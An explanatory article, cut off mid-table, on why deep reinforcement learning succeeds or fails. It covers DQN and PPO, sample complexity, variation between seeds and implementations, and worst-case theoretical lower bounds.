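# Why deep reinforcement learning succeeds in some environments and fails in others, and whether theory can bound its performance

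## What does it mean for deep reinforcement learning to succeed or fail?

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a family of methods that train neural networks by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, whereas in supervised learning a network learns from examples with the correct answers attached. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) adds a second difference, which is that the agent's actions affect the data it learns from next.

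Deep reinforcement learning became widely known through Atari 2600 games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013) trained one network design on seven games, using only the screen image and the score, and it beat a human expert on three. According to Castro (*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, 2025), agents have since reached superhuman scores after less than two hours of play, and researchers increasingly regard the Atari benchmark as saturated. Castro also observes that most real-world applications, perhaps all, have needed a team of specialists to make them work.

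Deep reinforcement learning succeeds inconsistently, even on benchmarks. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) ran PPO, a standard algorithm, on 155 environments from common test suites. Within five million steps, PPO found the best possible behaviour in 95 of them and failed to find it in the other 60.

### The basic terms, in five cells

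Theorists describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state), and a reward rule. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field (Murphy, 2024), includes a toy example small enough to work out by hand. An agent moves up or down a column of five cells, and the game ends when it enters the cell at either end. The three cells between are numbered 1 to 3 from the top. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

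A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In this game, "always move down" is an optimal policy. The random policy gives every action equal probability, which here amounts to a fair coin toss in each cell. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The action with the highest immediate reward can lead to a lower return. Bista gives the example of a drone that relays phone traffic. It gets more immediate reward by hovering over a crowd than by flying off to recharge, but it may fail its mission if it stays.

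Designers often weight early rewards more heavily than late ones, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The Q-function ties these pieces together. It gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state and then following a certain policy. For the five-cell game, with episodes that run until the agent reaches an end cell, the values are:

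| Cell and action | Optimal play afterwards, γ = 0 | Optimal play afterwards, γ = 0.9 | Optimal play afterwards, γ = 1 | Random play afterwards, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, up | 0 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2, down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the Q-function helps the agent choose an action only in cell 3. With γ = 1, it does not help in cell 2, because an agent that steps up can come back down and collect the same reward later. A value of 0.9 favours the shorter route. The choice of γ therefore changes which behaviour counts as best. Castro points out that this creates a mismatch for Atari, where researchers usually train agents to maximise discounted reward but report the undiscounted score.

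The last column shows that a Q-function always depends on a policy. Moving down from cell 1 is worth 1 if the agent plays well from then on, and 0.5 if it chooses its later moves by coin toss.

The horizon, T, is the number of steps in an episode. Suppose the game starts in cell 1 and stops after three steps. The agent has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences of moves. Only down, down, down earns the reward, so the random policy earns it in one episode out of eight on average.

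### How DQN and PPO learn

A table of six numbers is enough for five cells, and the classical method Q-learning can fill it in from experience. Every entry starts at zero, and γ is 0.9. The first time the agent moves down from cell 3, it receives a reward of 1, and the algorithm moves that entry towards 1. Later the agent moves down from cell 2. It receives no reward, but it lands in a cell whose best entry is now close to 1. The algorithm therefore moves the entry for cell 2 towards γ times that value, or about 0.9, and in this way the effect of the reward spreads backwards one cell at a time.

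No such table is possible for most problems of interest. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours, so the number of conceivable screens has about 70,800 digits. Far fewer can occur, but when Laidlaw and colleagues listed every reachable state of their 155 environments, some had more than 100 million, even after some of the games were cut short. An entry in a table also carries no information about any other entry, so the agent would have to learn afresh for every screen that differs by one pixel. A neural network replaces the table with a function that computes its values from shared weights, so correcting the estimate for one screen also shifts the estimates for similar screens.

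DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. In the version that Mnih and colleagues published in 2013, the network takes the last four screens, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and outputs one Q-value for each action. The agent stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory that holds the most recent million. After each step, the algorithm draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the weights so that Q(s, a) moves closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. That target contains one of the network's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping and can make training unstable. DQN explores with the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes takes one at random. In these experiments, the share of random choices fell from 100%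 to 10% over the first million frames and then stayed there.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, works on the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use a network that outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates the advantage A of each action taken, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than the policy's average from that state, and raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage while lowering the rest. Then it collects fresh data with the new policy and repeats. "Proximal" refers to a brake on each update. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the algorithm maximises the average of

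min( r·A , clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A ),

where clip holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had probability 0.50, the objective gives no further credit for pushing it above 0.60 in that round. PPO explores by drawing actions from its own policy, which starts out close to random. Practitioners can also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out.

Both algorithms rely on random exploration, which means they find rewards through chance in their choice of actions and don't seek out places the agent has not been. Exploration that does seek out such places is called strategic. One common form, which Murphy describes, adds a bonus to the reward that is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a state. In the five-cell game, if an agent with this bonus had moved up from cell 1 once, it would lean towards moving down the next time. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues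 (2023) remark in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* that most theoretical work studies strategic exploration, while working systems often use only random exploration.

### Sample complexity

The usual measure of how hard an environment is for an algorithm is sample complexity: the number of environment steps the algorithm needs before it can be expected to return a good policy. "Expected" and "good" both need pinning down. For environments without randomness, Laidlaw and colleagues ask for an even chance of a perfect result:

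N = the smallest n for which P( J(πₙ) = J* ) ≥ 1/2.

Here πₙ is the policy that the algorithm returns after n steps, J is a policy's expected return, and J* is the best possible expected return. To estimate N, they run the algorithm several times and take the median number of steps needed to reach the optimum. For environments with randomness, where requiring an optimal policy may be unrealistic, the later paper by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues sets a tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ. The sample complexity is then the smallest n for which J(πₙ) ≥ J* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

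The sample complexity of the three-step version of the five-cell game is easy to bound. An algorithm can play at random until it reaches the reward, then repeat the moves that led there. Each random episode has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching the reward, so the chance of reaching it within six episodes is 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55%. Six episodes of three steps make 18 steps, so the sample complexity is at most 18.

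A practitioner would want such a number before paying for the training. For a robot that makes 20 decisions a second, an upper bound of five million steps means that about three days of continuous operation would give at least an even chance of success. A lower bound of a trillion steps means that the robot would need at least about 1,600 years to reach the same chance, which is a good reason to redesign the task. An upper bound of a trillion steps is much less informative, since the true figure could still be five million. Even a bound that is wrong in scale could be useful if it ranked tasks correctly by difficulty, or predicted whether a change to the rewards would make learning faster. Laidlaw and colleagues want a useful theory to do both.

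Whether an agent succeeds also depends on the standard used. Mnih and colleagues compared their agents with a human player, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues counted only an optimal policy as success. An agent that beats every human at a game can therefore still fail by the second standard.

### Three kinds of failure

Deep reinforcement learning fails most plainly when the agent never finds a good policy. The famous example is DQN, whose developers tested it on 49 Atari games in an expanded study published in *Nature* in 2015. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a commentary on that study, the agent reached at least 75% of human-level performance on 29 games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked doors.

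Training can also fail on a task that the agent could have learned, either because training is unstable or because the outcome depends on luck. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) lists sudden divergence of the training loss and the collapse of a policy among the forms of instability. Schulman and colleagues found severe instability when they removed the brake from PPO and trained it on seven simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that the random policy stood at 0 and the best result at 1. The average was 0.82 with the brake set as above. Without the brake, it fell to −0.39 because training on one robot, a running figure called HalfCheetah, left the agent far worse than the random policy it had begun with.

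Luck affects a training run's result through the random seed, the number that determines the run's chance events. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with the same reward objective but different seeds, where the effect under study was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who had done only the second run would have reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other two.

The remaining kind of failure occurs when an agent trains well but performs badly in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested for this by training agents on ordinary Atari games and then running them on altered versions without further training. Scores dropped sharply, even though most of the changes made the games simpler and others, such as new colours, should have made no difference. Such a mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift.

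Even a strong guarantee against one of these failures does not generally cover the others. Sample complexity defined with an even chance of success describes the median run, so half of all runs can still fail. Choosing a small δ makes failed runs rare, but the guarantee still covers only the policy returned at the end, and performance may swing wildly during training. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) scored algorithms separately on steadiness within a run, agreement between runs, and consistency of the finished policy from one episode to the next. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

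A guarantee of stable training does not rule out the first kind of failure either. Murphy notes that policy gradient methods, which include PPO, provably converge to a local optimum for many common types of policy. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, and it can be worthless. In the five-cell game, an agent that always moves up from cell 1 earns zero in every episode. Its training is perfectly steady, but its experience contains no reward to learn from.

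The gap is widest between training and use, since J, as defined above, is the return in the environment where the agent trained. If someone moves the reward to the top end cell after training, "always move down" earns nothing, but the bound of 18 steps still holds. A guarantee that covers both versions of the game does not help, because it ensures only that an agent would learn whichever version it trained on. Conversely, one can prove that "always move down" reaches the bottom from any of the three cells within three steps, and the proof holds whether the policy took 18 steps to learn, took a billion, or was written by hand.

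## How much do results vary between runs, settings and benchmarks?

The same deep RL algorithm can give very different results on the same task. Henderson, Islam and colleagues made this widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained four algorithms on simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper and the running HalfCheetah. They changed one thing at a time and usually did five runs per configuration.

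Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value probably exaggerates the strength of the evidence, since there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five and some will differ by luck. Still, a paper could have reported either group as its result. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

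Scores also depended on the size of the network and the implementation used. PPO scored about 2,200 on HalfCheetah when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. The larger network raised the score of another algorithm, DDPG, from about 4,200 to 5,580. Three published implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, scored about 1,940, 830 and 205.

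### Why a handful of runs misleads

Most papers report only the average of their runs, without indicating how much it might change if someone repeated the experiment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that three to ten runs were the norm. The main reason was the computing time required, since five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time.

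To test how reliable results from so few runs are, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps of play on each of 26 games. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each hundred, treating each set as if it came from a separate paper. The median across games, the customary summary, varied widely from one set to the next. One published ranking, which put an algorithm called OTR above one called DER, may have been wrong. They concluded that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough.

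Few groups can afford that, so they proposed better summaries of small samples. One is the interquartile mean (IQM): put the scores from all runs and games in order, drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. Suppose five seeds on one game give these scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1:

0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 4.1

The mean is 1.3, although only one run beat the human. A quarter of five runs is 1.25 runs, so the IQM leaves out the lowest score and a quarter of the next one, and does the same at the top:

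IQM = (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.75 × 1.0) / 2.5 = 0.78

If the lucky run had scored 40 instead of 4.1, the mean would be about 8.5 and the IQM would still be 0.78.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval around every summary, computed with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws five scores from the five above, allowing repeats, computes their summary, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these summaries form the interval. In about a third of the draws the 4.1 is missing, and the mean is at most 1.0. In about a quarter it appears at least twice, and the mean is at least 1.7. These five runs are therefore not enough to tell whether the algorithm's average is above human level. With many games, the bootstrap redraws the runs within each game and pools the scores, which gives useful intervals from about ten runs per game.

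When Agarwal and colleagues calculated confidence intervals, several published advances looked doubtful. On six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one algorithm that had been reported to outperform another had only a 40–50% chance of doing so on a randomly chosen game.

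The IQM suits comparisons between algorithms, but it is a poor guide to whether training will succeed, because it drops the lowest quarter of runs, which may be the failures. Confidence intervals have a similar limitation. They measure uncertainty about the average, so they narrow as runs are added even though the spread between runs does not.

### How wide is the spread now?

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much results vary between runs by running each algorithm 100 times on each task. They expressed the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a percentage of the possible range of scores. The table gives the average gap on 21 robot tasks where every algorithm had at least some reasonably good runs. SAC is a standard algorithm for robot control, and the two versions of TD-MPC also learn a model of the environment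 and plan with it.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Gap between 5th and 95th percentile runs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% |

In their supervised learning experiments, the gap never exceeded 5%.

Runs often do not cluster around their average. On the pendulum-swingup task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside the usual error band of one standard deviation around the mean. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a similar case in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A run either solves the task with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. The same program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, and no single run scores close to either average.

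Some kinds of training are steadier. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) covers agents that learn from a fixed dataset to reach given goals, and finds that seeds matter little there compared with the choice of settings. The variances it reports correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in the success rate. That is small beside the difference between a good and a bad configuration, but large beside the gains that many papers claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works out the consequence for a standard deviation σ of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

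n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

seeds for each of the two versions. A gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

Training runs have become easier to repeat exactly. In *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on the robot simulator Gazebo, five runs with the same seed produced identical networks. This helps in finding bugs but doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. With different seeds, the final return still had a standard deviation of 7% of its mean.

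Faster simulators have also made it practical to run more seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tests 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, though on the hardest tasks it was still around 30% with ten.

Progress in the algorithms themselves has been less consistent. TD-MPC varies less than PPO, but on 17 of 48 tasks even its 95th percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. On five Atari games, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did so much better than DQN that its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best. But its spread was almost as wide, at 14% against DQN's 17%.

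### Settings and code

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the discount factor or the number of stored steps. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow, not including the shape of the network. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as its average score when tuned separately for each environment minus its average score with the best single combination of settings used in all of them.

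For example, suppose setting A scores 1.0 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while setting B scores 0.4 and 0.9. Choosing the better setting for each environment gives an average of 0.95. The best single setting is B, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.30.

Adkins and colleagues ran PPO more than 4.3 million times with various forms of normalisation, which rescales the observations, value estimates or advantages. The variants that raised PPO's tuned score also made it more sensitive to its settings, although practitioners often expect normalisation to make tuning easier. Tanaka and Mahmood found that normalising the signals inside PPO's networks narrowed the spread between seeds. The two results are compatible, because an algorithm can be consistent across seeds at any given setting and still need a different setting for each task.

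Tuning can decide which algorithm wins. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. A method called SimPLe beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, but other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the shorter training time, renamed it DER, and beat SimPLe with it.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which trained ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets. No algorithm was consistently best, careful tuning produced a different ranking from the published settings, and different subsets of the datasets gave conflicting rankings.

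Two implementations of PPO can behave differently even with the same hyperparameters. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five popular implementations on 56 Atari games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. The three better implementations still differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced part of this to a default limit on episode length. Two of the three libraries ended every episode after 108,000 frames, while the third let episodes run longer. On the game Atlantis, imposing the limit cut the third library's average score from 2.1 million to 0.85 million, in line with the others. This change removed the significant differences in three of the nine games.

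### Which problem did the agent solve?

An episode limit belongs to the environment and not to PPO, so those libraries were setting slightly different tasks under the same name. Castro argues that this is a general problem, which he calls the formalism-implementation gap. Researchers define their algorithms for MDPs and test them on software, but they rarely spell out which MDP the software implements. His main example is Atari, where every part of the definition turns out to depend on choices in the code:

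- **States.** A single screen is not a full state, since a still picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. This is why DQN receives four screens at a time. The usual software also repeats each action for four frames, and changing either number can change DQN's results a great deal. Castro concludes that Atari is really a partially observable MDP, in which the agent's observations do not fully reveal the state.
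- **Actions.** The joystick and its button allow 18 inputs. Most libraries remove the ones that make no difference in a particular game, which leaves eight in Phoenix.
- **Rewards.** Agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 1,000 looks the same as a reward of 1.
- **Transitions.** Some libraries end the episode when the player loses a life, while others wait until the game is over. CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 do the former by default, Gymnasium and Dopamine the latter, and the choice can strongly affect scores.

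The choice of games can also change how algorithms rank, as Castro found when he compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games. He wants researchers to state all these choices, to tune on one set of games and test on another, and to rely less on aggregate scores and more on results for each game.

That last piece of advice is in tension with the approach of Agarwal and colleagues, who included Castro. Their approach pools results from many games, which makes five or ten runs informative. Per-game results are better for understanding why an algorithm fails, but they need many more runs per game.

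### Testing a theory against noisy results

Suppose a researcher tests a theory that predicts from the MDP alone which tasks PPO will solve, using a list of solved tasks such as the 95 out of 155 that Laidlaw and colleagues recorded. We can hardly expect the theory to match the list better than a second round of training would. If PPO solves a task in 70% of runs, the majority of five runs will still fail about 16% of the time. If it solves a task in half of runs, the majority is as likely to fail as to succeed. Some mismatches will therefore be noise, and researchers can find out how many only by repeating the training.

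Pass-or-fail measures are especially noisy. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents on a small grid world, saved them at intervals, and tested each saved agent several times without further training. One measure counted the task as learned once an agent had a success rate of at least 75% on two tests in a row. About 76% of the variation in this measure came from chance in the test episodes rather than differences between the trained agents. Detecting a 10-point gap between two algorithms would take about 100 seeds with this measure, but only about ten with the final success rate. Researchers testing a theory can remove much of this noise by running more test episodes, which takes much less compute than extra training.

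How much the remaining noise matters depends on the claim being tested. If a bound puts the number of steps required at a trillion and PPO learns in a million, variation between seeds could not plausibly explain the gap. Some failures are also consistent across implementations. For example, all five versions of PPO that Hundal and colleagues tested failed on Montezuma's Revenge. Noise matters more when comparing two theories that make similar predictions, or when testing a theory's prediction about whether a small change to the rewards will speed up learning.

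Averaging over more runs does not remove the effect of hyperparameters. If PPO fails with its default settings, the environment may be hard or the settings may be wrong. But if researchers keep tuning until PPO succeeds, a theory that predicted success will look more accurate than it should. A fair comparison gives every environment the same tuning budget, fixed in advance.

Even so, the outcome partly depends on things outside the MDP. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) reports a test on 160 artificial control problems with known optimal values, so it was clear how far each policy fell short. Two versions of PPO, each trained on half of the problems, differed only in the optimizer, the rule that uses errors to adjust the network's weights. The variance of the shortfall was about 2.6 times as large with one optimizer as with the other.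 A theory whose only input is the environment would make the same prediction for both.

Researchers also have to compute a bound for the same version of the environment that the agent trained in. In Phoenix, having 18 actions instead of eight gives about 3,300 times as many ten-move sequences, although the extra actions add nothing to the game. A bound that counts action sequences would change by that factor, and repeating each action for four frames would cut the horizon to a quarter. If the versions differ, the bound could be far from the agent's results for reasons unrelated to the theory.

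## What does worst-case theory guarantee, and why does it not match practice?

The hardest environment for learning by trial and error works like a combination lock. At each of T steps, the agent picks one of A actions. One sequence of T actions earns a reward of 1, and all the others earn 0. The agent gets no feedback along the way about whether its actions are correct, so a failed episode rules out only that sequence.

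There are A^T sequences. Suppose the rewarded one is equally likely to be any of them, and an algorithm has tried n different sequences. The chance that it has found the reward is n/A^T. If it hasn't, it can still guess an untried sequence, which raises its chance of returning the right one to (n + 1)/A^T. For an even chance it therefore needs at least A^T/2 − 1 episodes of T steps each. Laidlaw and colleagues state the result for environments without randomness: whatever the algorithm, there is one with a sample complexity of at least

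T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. No such environment needs more than T⌈A^T/2⌉ steps, because an algorithm can try half of all sequences, chosen at random, and return the best.

With two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Trying half of them (524,288) at 20 steps each takes about 10.5 million steps. For 40-step sequences, trying half takes about 22 trillion steps.

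These formulas contain only A and T, so they give the same number for every game with the same number of actions and steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the upper bound is about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million. Among the environments that PPO solved, the bound was typically 72 billion times too high. It was also a poor guide to which environments PPO would solve. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best cut-off on the bound classified 63% of the 155 environments correctly, compared with 61% for predicting success every time.

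### Exploration with confidence bonuses

The agent can learn more from most environments than from the lock. In a corridor of 20 cells, for example, each cell has two moves. One leads to the next cell, and the other leads to a dead end, where the agent stays until the episode is over. The right move in the last cell earns the reward. The random policy still succeeds only once in 2²⁰ episodes on average, so it needs about 14.5 million steps for an even chance of earning the reward.

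An agent that records which moves it has tried in each cell can do far better. It heads for the nearest untried move, so each episode tests at least one new state-action pair. With S states and A actions there are S·A pairs, so if episodes last T steps and nothing is random, an algorithm of this kind, R-MAX, needs at most S·A·T steps. The corridor has 21 states (counting the dead end), 2 actions and episodes of 20 steps, so the bound is 21 × 2 × 20 = 840 steps.

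When outcomes are random, one try is not enough, and algorithms use a confidence bonus instead. A recent example comes from Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*. Every Q-value starts at T, the highest possible return if no reward exceeds 1. As experience comes in, the algorithm lowers each estimate towards

reward + average value of the next state + bonus,

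where the bonus is at most a constant times T·√(log(2SAN/δ)/n). Here n counts the recent visits to that state and action, N is the total number of training steps, and δ is the permitted failure probability. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the action is good, the agent collects the reward. If it isn't, the visits add up, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on to something else.

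Steier's (2025) survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best algorithms come within ε of the optimal return after about S·A·T³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate in every environment. This number is polynomial, growing as a fixed power of S, A, T and 1/ε, whereas A^T grows exponentially with T.

With image inputs, however, S is too large for visit counts to be useful. An agent with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so n stays at 0 or 1 and almost every state gets a similar exploration bonus.

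The state count does better on the games that Laidlaw and colleagues shortened so that they could list every state, where S·A·T was typically within a factor of 20 of the number of steps PPO needed. But it ranked the games by difficulty poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. One reason is that the bound applies to an algorithm that seeks out new states, and PPO does not. Another is that S·A·T does not depend on the rewards, although a game that rewards every correct move is much easier than one that gives a reward only at the end.

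### Measures that replace the number of states

A neural network does not learn each state separately, so theorists have looked for quantities that reflect how much there really is to learn.

The simplest approach assumes a linear MDP. Each pair of state and action comes with a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a), and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of them:

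r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ and p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·ψ(s′).

The Q-function of every policy is then a weighted sum of the features too, so the agent has to learn d weights instead of a value for every state. Jin, Jordan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that least-squares regression with a confidence bonus learns such environments with polynomial data and computing time, however many states there are. Steier gives the rate as about d³T⁴/ε² episodes. A polynomial number of episodes can still be large. With ten features, 20 steps and a permitted error of 1, the formula gives 160 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

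The bigger obstacle is the features. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) point out in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* that nobody has features for realistic tasks that are known to satisfy the two equations. Steier warns against taking them from an arbitrary deep network, because the guarantee would no longer apply. Low-rank MDPs relax the requirement by assuming only that suitable features exist, so the algorithm must find them. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for this case. It measures computation by the number and accuracy of calls to a supervised-learning routine, so the result depends on that routine succeeding.

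Bellman rank covers a wider range of environments. An optimal Q-function is consistent, meaning that the value of an action equals its reward plus the expected value of the best next action. A candidate's Bellman error is the amount by which it violates this equation. Bellman rank is defined on a table with a row for every policy and a column for every candidate Q-function, where each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error on the states that the policy visits. The rank is the number of rows needed to produce all the others as weighted sums. If it is small, testing the candidates under a few well-chosen policies identifies all the inconsistent ones, and the amount of data needed grows with the rank instead of the number of states. But filling in the table would require knowing where every policy leads, so the rank is unknown for a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

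The eluder dimension measures how long a learner can keep encountering inputs whose values it cannot predict from earlier ones. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, two functions in the set nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably on that one. For functions that are linear in d features, it is roughly d. For neural networks, it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A ReLU unit, the standard building block, outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so it can be zero almost everywhere and positive in one small region. Seeing zeros elsewhere does not rule that region out, and the number of possible regions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves a lower bound of (R/4ε)^(d/2) for ReLU functions, where d is the number of input dimensions, R limits the size of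 the functions and ε is the precision. With R/4ε = 2 and d = 100, the bound is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

The decision-estimation coefficient, which comes from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), is more general still. It is the value of a game in which the learner picks a mixture of policies and an opponent then picks the true environment from a set of possibilities:

min over mixtures, max over environments, of (return lost − λ × information gained).

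The information term measures how different the outcomes would look from what the learner currently expects, and λ sets its weight. A low coefficient means that the learner can always either perform well or find out why it is performing badly. The combination lock has a high coefficient, since nearly every attempt loses the reward and reveals almost nothing. Conserva and colleagues note that the coefficient may well be finite for environments of interest but is intractable to compute, since that would mean optimising over every policy and every possible environment.

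### When a linear Q-function is not enough

Linear MDPs restrict the whole environment. A weaker assumption is that only the optimal Q-function is linear in d known features. In supervised learning, fitting d weights takes a number of examples polynomial in d, but here the examples would have to be returns from optimal play, which the agent cannot produce until it knows how to play optimally.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that an algorithm can need exponentially many samples even when the optimal action-value function is linear in known features and a simulator can start from any state. Their construction relies on a d-dimensional space having room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Each direction is an action, and the unknown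 weights of the linear function point along one of them. That action is better than the rest, but by the last step its advantage is exponentially small and hidden by randomness in the rewards.

That proof relies on the best action being only slightly better than the others. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that even when the best action is always clearly better, learning can take exponentially many samples if the agent has no simulator and must begin each episode at the start. In the paper's environment, the agent learns about the secret action only by choosing it or by surviving to the last step. Every other action ends the useful part of the episode at least half the time, so the chance of surviving 20 of them is less than one in a million.

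Choosing the secret action by luck is just as unlikely, but only because the construction has about e^(d/288) actions, which reaches a million at roughly 4,000 features, compared with 18 in Atari. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) removed much of this objection by proving an exponential lower bound that needs far fewer actions, about the smaller of d^¼ and T^½. It also showed that the number of queries needed is polynomial in several of these settings when the number of actions, A, is fixed. However, A appears in the exponent, as (dT/ε)^A. If dT/ε is 1,000, that expression is a million for two actions and 10⁵⁴ for 18.

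Even with enough data, computing a good policy may take too long. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) turns a logic puzzle into an environment. The puzzle is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", holds. Each state is one setting of the variables. The agent sees a clause that fails and chooses which of its three variables to flip. At least one of the flips must bring it closer to the solution, where a large reward waits. A good policy therefore solves the puzzle, which no known algorithm does quickly in general. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) raises the lower bound on computing time to exponential, under a stronger assumption about how hard such puzzles are.

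The five results assume different things. In the table, Q* and V* are the values of actions and states under optimal play.

| Result | What is linear | Access | Actions | What is random | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisz and colleagues, 2020 | Q* | Simulator | Exponentially many | Final rewards | Samples exponential in min(d, T) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Q*, with a clear best action | Episodes from the start | Exponentially many | Transitions | Samples exponential in min(d, T) |
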